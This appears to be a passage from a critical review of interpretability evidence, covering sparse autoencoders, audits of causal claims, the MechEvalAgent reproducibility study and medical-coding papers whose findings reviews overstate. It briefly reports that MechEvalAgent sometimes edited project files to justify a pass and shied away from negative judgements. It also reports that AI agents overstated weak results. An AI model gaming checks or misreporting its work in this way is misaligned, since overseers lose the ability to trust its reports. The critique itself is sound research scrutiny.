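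*Sparse Autoencoders in Protein Engineering Campaigns* applies steering to enzymes and reports higher *predicted* activity. A predictor can be wrong about steered sequences because few of its training examples resemble them. Only measuring the enzymes' activity can rule out this error, and a convincing comparison requires measuring many designs. If 30% of steered designs and 20% of random designs worked, a laboratory would have to make about 290 of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

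## Audits of papers, and how reviews restate their findings

The studies on code, medicine and biology aren't a random sample, so we can't tell from them how common their faults are. Two audits from 2026 cover more papers, although nearly all of them come from machine learning. Most physicians and developers will read neither the studies nor the audits. They will read a one-sentence summary in a review, and that summary can differ a lot from the original finding.

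### Assumptions behind causal claims

A successful intervention shows that something changed the output, but often not why. Suppose a medical model recommends penicillin for an infected throat unless the patient's chart records an allergy to it. Researchers save an activation from a chart with the allergy and patch it into charts without it, and the model stops recommending penicillin in 40 of 50 cases. They conclude that the activation represents the allergy. It could instead represent something more general, such as "this chart contains a warning", that makes the model less likely to recommend any drug.

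Both explanations predict the same 40 changes, and both predict that a control patch from an ordinary chart would change nothing. A patch from a chart that warns of a risk of falls could distinguish them, because only the vaguer explanation predicts that the model would still drop penicillin.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, call this a problem of identification, a term from econometrics. Evidence identifies a cause only if, together with some assumptions, it rules out the rival explanations. In the penicillin example, the researchers assumed that the patch carried over the allergy and nothing else that matters. Lin and Liu want authors to write such assumptions down.

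Their main audit covers ten hand-picked papers from several lines of research, including *Towards Monosemanticity*. One coder searched the main text of each. None had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, though six discussed some of those assumptions. Five papers treated a validation score, such as the size of a patching effect, as causal support without stating what else had to be true, and three partly did so. The other two, both mainly about how these methods fail, distinguished the validation score from the causal claim.

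The lack of a section on assumptions is weak evidence by itself, because machine learning has no custom of writing one and authors can state their assumptions anywhere in a paper. The use of validation scores is more worrying, but the count of papers that do this depends on one person's judgement. Lin and Liu also mistakenly write in the audit that *Towards Monosemanticity* attributed behaviour to features in GPT-2, when Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model.

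For a larger audit, two people independently coded 30 papers using only the title, abstract, venue, year and type of method. Lin and Liu report that none of the 30 has a section on assumptions, and they treat this as their most robust result. But coders can't tell from an abstract which sections a paper contains, so they could have recorded none even if half of the papers had such a section. The evidence about full papers still comes from the original ten.

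| What the coders judged | Same answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of claim in the abstract | 80% | 0.56 |
| Whether the authors disclose assumptions | 57% | 0.26 |
| Whether they test if the claim could be false | 77% | 0.52 |
| Whether a validation score stands in for assumptions | 77% | 0.43 |

A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The coders agreed about the disclosure of assumptions in 57% of the papers, when chance alone would produce about 42%. Lin and Liu think this low agreement reflects how vaguely authors state their assumptions. They may be right, but a vague coding rule or having only an abstract to read would have the same effect. The number of papers that substitute a validation score for assumptions is 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu settle the coders' disagreements, and they warn against treating it as a precise estimate.

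They propose that papers include a numbered list of assumptions, with the evidence for each and an account of how the conclusions change if it fails. Authors would also have to test each core assumption, analyse what happens when it is violated, or at least describe a result that would count against it. The last option takes little effort, since an author could describe the falls experiment and never run it, much as software engineers can admit to a threat to validity without addressing it. Still, a reviewer who knows nothing about activations could read that description and ask for the experiment.

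### Rerunning the code

Lin and Liu's coders read papers, whereas Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, also reran the experiments. They built MechEvalAgent, an AI system based on Claude Code that compares a project's conclusions with its results, runs its code and tests whether its findings hold for a new model or new data. They used it on 30 pieces of mechanistic interpretability research. AI agents had produced 20 of these, half by repeating known results and half by investigating open questions, such as how a model detects sarcasm. The other ten were code repositories from human researchers' projects.

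Over 90% of the 30 projects had at least one reproducibility failure, but passing every item is a demanding standard. The reproducibility checklist has up to 11 items, including one on duplicated code, and a project failed an item if any of MechEvalAgent's three runs failed it. A project with a 79% chance of passing each of ten independent checks would still fail at least one 91% of the time.

The appendix separates the human projects from the rest.

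| | Human projects | AI replications | AI open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks passed, all kinds | 78.9% | 75.0% | 75.7% |
| Adequate error bars or significance tests | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Agreement between MechEvalAgent and the human expert | 80.5% | 86.4% | 80.5% |
| Time the human expert needed | 3.35 hours | 1.0 hour | 2.3 hours |

The human projects did only slightly better overall, and the clearest difference was in reporting uncertainty. Bai and colleagues do not say how many human projects had a reproducibility failure, but they report failures in "over 90%" of all 30 projects. That means at least 28, so at least eight of the ten human projects must have had one. In one human project, the code for training probes and testing resistance to attacks was missing, although the paper reported results from both. In another, a notebook would not open. All the failures to generalise were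 in human projects, partly because their demonstration code often worked only with a particular type of model.

The worst errors of interpretation in the published examples came from the AI agents. One reported that its result "strongly supports" a hypothesis, although the circuit it had found retained −4.2% of the model's original performance. Another claimed to have found the circuit for recognising unanswerable questions, but in its own control test, removing that circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. An agent that runs interpretability experiments on a hospital's model is likely to make similar errors.

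Three of the paper's authors also checked the projects by hand, one person per project. They found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of these and raised 51 others. The 51 are hard to interpret. On the duplicated-code item, the system and the human experts agreed on only 30–40% of projects, usually because the system objected to repeated code that the experts accepted. That item alone could account for about 20 of the extra problems. The appendix's averages for problems that only the system found also add up to about 137 across the 30 projects, not 51.

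The experts rated the system's reasoning above 4.7 out of 5, but they had helped to build it. Bai and colleagues report that in early runs the system sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, and that it tended to avoid negative judgements when an instruction was ambiguous.

When the system couldn't run code, its agreement with the experts fell from above 80% to about 45%. But rerunning code doesn't correct a comparison with the wrong baseline. Tahimic and Cheng's script would presumably return the same F1 for predicting wrong programs, which is still lower than the F1 from calling every program wrong. The checklist has no item on simpler baselines, and a finding can pass the generalisation test with a single new example. None of the ten human projects came from medicine, biology or software engineering, although one concerned financial question answering.

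### A medical coding study and its restatement

In their *JMIR AI* article on SAEs for clinicians, Metzger and colleagues compare SAEs with an older method called label attention. They write, without giving numbers, that in a medical coding study, label attention highlighted irrelevant words "due to polysemanticity", while SAEs "provided more mechanistically grounded explanations".

*Beyond Label Attention* (Wu, Wu and Sun, 2024) concerns medical coding, which means assigning standard codes for diagnoses and procedures to a patient's notes, for billing and research among other uses. Label attention scores how relevant each word in a note is to each code. It sometimes gives high scores to words that seem meaningless, such as "and" for a postoperative wound infection. Wu, Wu and Sun trained SAEs on a medical language model and found that the features active on this "and" concerned wounds that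 fail to heal.

They attribute the odd highlighting to polysemantic neurons but do not test this. A simpler explanation is that a transformer gathers information from surrounding words at every token. Whether or not any neuron is polysemantic, an "and" next to "wound" can carry information about the wound, just as "to" carried information about the chest pain in the toy example.

More importantly, the SAE did not replace label attention. In the main test, label attention first picked out the important words, and the researchers then removed SAE features from only those words. They divided the fall in the most likely code's probability by the total change in the other codes' probabilities, so a higher ratio means a more targeted effect. They also tested several baselines and SPINE, an SAE with a different sparsity penalty.

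| Method | Removal ratio, with label attention | Stop words linked to the right code | Experts who found the odd word out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.326 | 91% | 49% |
| SPINE | 0.319 | 89% | 56% |
| Principal components | 0.318 | 53% | 41% |
| Single numbers of the activation | 0.273 | 61% | 45% |
| Random encoder | 0.002 | 37% | 44% |
| Deleting the whole word | 0.316 | not tested | not tested |

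The SAE's ratio is only 3% higher than the ratio for deleting the whole word, which needs no SAE. The SAEs also depended on label attention to choose the words, and without it the ratio fell to 0.005 for the SAE and 0.061 for SPINE. A clinician who read only Metzger and colleagues' sentence would probably think that SAEs had beaten label attention.

The result for stop words (common words such as "and") looks much stronger, but the test may have favored the SAE. For each stop word that label attention had highlighted, the researchers took the features most active on it, looked up the ten codes linked to each feature, and checked whether the right code was among them. The cut-off was the top 3.5% of features, which allows up to 215 of the SAE's 6,144 features but only about 27 of the baselines' 768. The SAE could therefore have had up to eight times as many guesses, though the real advantage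 may be smaller because many SAE features are zero on any given word. A fair test would give every method the same number of codes.

The last column comes from a test with a licensed physician and a medical trainee, both collaborators on the project. They saw four words that strongly activated a feature and one unrelated word, each in context, and had to pick the unrelated one. Guessing would give 20%. The SAE scored 49% and the random encoder 44%, both well above guessing, but with about 100 features per method, a five-point gap could easily be chance. SPINE's 12-point lead is also only borderline significant (p ≈ 0.09). Words that strongly activate the same random direction evidently have something in common too, much as Heap and colleagues found with random networks.

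Random controls did surprisingly well elsewhere in the paper. Setting features to a very high value could switch on 3,681 codes with SPINE and the same number with the random encoder. When Wu, Wu and Sun repeated the stop-word test, SPINE's features matched the codes they switched on far better than the random encoder's did, at 89% against 26%. In the appendix, they kept only an SAE feature's contribution and discarded the rest of the activation. The probability of the right code fell by 0.14 with the SAE and 0.46 with SPINE, but did not fall with random embeddings. They call this remarkable and leave it for future work.

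They also list a limitation that counts against the restatement. The words that label attention linked to a code were more alike in meaning than the words linked to an SAE feature, with an average similarity of 0.42 against 0.31 for the top two words. They write that this limits how well people can understand the SAE's dictionary. The restatement in *JMIR AI* includes none of these caveats.

Metzger and colleagues do not cite *DILA*, another 2024 paper by Wu, Wu and Sun, which has better evidence for readable medical features. *DILA* trains the SAE together with the coding model and includes a similar odd-one-out test on 100 features. The two experts were right 67% and 69% of the time with SAE features, and 43% and 42% with the numbers that ordinary label attention uses. Random sets of words gave about 20%. This gap is much larger than the one in the other paper, but *DILA* lacks the random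 encoder that was so informative there.

### Who has to label the features?

Metzger and colleagues also write that physicians "must be hired" to label features, and they treat the expense as a major obstacle. Their citation for this is a paper on chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer. Judging by its title, the paper is unrelated to labelling features.

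In *DILA*, a medical version of the language model Llama 3 labelled the features. It first took the odd-one-out test on all 6,088 active features and passed on 3,524 of them (58%), then wrote a summary of each feature it had passed. Physicians checked a sample. On the 100 features that everyone judged, the model passed on 59%, fewer than either expert. There is therefore a good case for paying physicians to review labels, particularly the less obvious ones, which is much less work than labelling a whole dictionary.

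Two more of the article's references look misplaced. The definition of mechanistic interpretability cites a study of chatbots' recommendations in an emergency department. A sentence on how researchers have begun to map the inside of models cites a randomised trial of chatbots and physicians' diagnostic reasoning. A numbering mistake during revision could explain all three. Readers can't use these references to check the claims, and a reviewer could have noticed the problem by reading the titles.

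### From billing codes to "aiding physicians"

Barbosa and colleagues write in their review of explainable AI in healthcare (*Diagnostics*, September 2026) that attention-based methods are part of models used in diagnosis and are "directly aiding physicians". The source appears to be *TransICD*, a 2021 paper on a model for medical coding, which records diagnoses that someone has already made. A model can assign codes accurately without helping physicians diagnose patients. Evidence that it aids physicians would have to come from a study of physicians.

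Barbosa and colleagues' passage on mechanistic interpretability in medical imaging summarises an earlier scoping review, which itself summarises other papers. They write that researchers can use patching to trace how information flows from a scan to the words of a generated report, but they name no experiment, model or result, so readers can't tell whether somebody has done this or only proposed it. In the next sentence they more cautiously describe verifiable explanations as something the approach "seeks to provide".

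They disclose that one person screened the literature, that nobody formally assessed the quality of the studies, and that AI tools helped find papers, summarise them and extract data. Any of these could lead a review to state a claim more strongly than its source does, although it is impossible to know whether that happened here.

Some restatements get the method wrong. *Large language model developments*, a 2026 overview, describes autoencoders as learning a "compressed, lower-dimensional representation", with no exception for the sparse autoencoders that researchers use on language models. The sparse autoencoder in *Beyond Label Attention* expanded 768 numbers into 6,144. Metzger and colleagues explain this correctly.

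Arul Selvam and Tamije Selvy (2026) write in *Bridging trust and performance in intelligent systems* that SAEs let researchers trace concepts across layers, but a standard SAE covers only one layer. Metzger and colleagues also keep this caveat, and add that even a set of SAEs on several layers would not faithfully reconstruct a model's reasoning.

These examples can't establish how often reviews distort their sources, but in each one the review left out the numbers. Including 0.326 and 0.316 would have made "more mechanistically grounded" hard to justify, because the two figures differ by only 0.01.

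### Caveats that reviewers kept

The most important caveat in the *JMIR AI* article is that SAEs are "post hoc auditing tools rather than clinical validation tools". Metzger and colleagues explain that features can suggest how a model might fail but can't establish that its advice is correct or safe. The caveat is as clear as any in the technical literature, and physicians are more likely to read it in *JMIR AI*.

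Metzger and colleagues say that SAEs do not give a faithful account of a model's reasoning. They later suggest using SAEs to judge how a model reached its conclusion, much as a teacher checks a medical student's reasoning, which would require such an account. They also conclude that SAEs could increase trust in a model's output, but they cite no study in which SAEs had that effect.

Barbosa and colleagues warn that attention weights do not fully establish what caused an output, and that an explanation can look clinically plausible without reflecting how the model works. They recommend deleting the inputs that an explanation marks as important and measuring how much the output changes, and repeating the explanation with a different random seed. Both checks would also work well for SAE features.

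Arul Selvam and Tamije Selvy note that mechanistic interpretability has no standard evaluation and is hard to explain to clinicians. They were proposing a rival method, so they had a reason to mention these weaknesses, but both points are fair.

### Do clinicians or developers trust and use these explanations?

None of these papers measures whether clinicians or developers use SAE explanations in their work, or whether the explanations change their decisions. The experts in *Beyond Label Attention* and *DILA* judged whether words belonged together, which tests whether a feature is understandable but doesn't show that it is useful to them.

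Arul Selvam and Tamije Selvy report higher trust ratings from users for their own method, which scores the words in a prompt and does not use SAEs. A later review would be wrong to cite the paper as evidence that mechanistic interpretability increases trust. Trust is also a poor target, since explanations in the dermatology experiment raised it with no significant gain in accuracy.

Barbosa and colleagues propose a better measure, the performance of clinicians who have explainable AI minus the performance of clinicians working alone. This measure still overstates the explanation's effect, because clinicians usually receive the AI's prediction along with it. In the experiment with 35 neurosurgeons described earlier, the measured gain would be 6.0 percentage points, although the heatmap itself added a statistically insignificant 0.8.

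A trial of SAE features would therefore need a group of clinicians who see only the prediction, and ideally another group who see it with labels from randomly chosen features. The same design would work for developers, who could look for a bug with only the model's warning, with the warning and the real feature labels, or with the warning and random labels.
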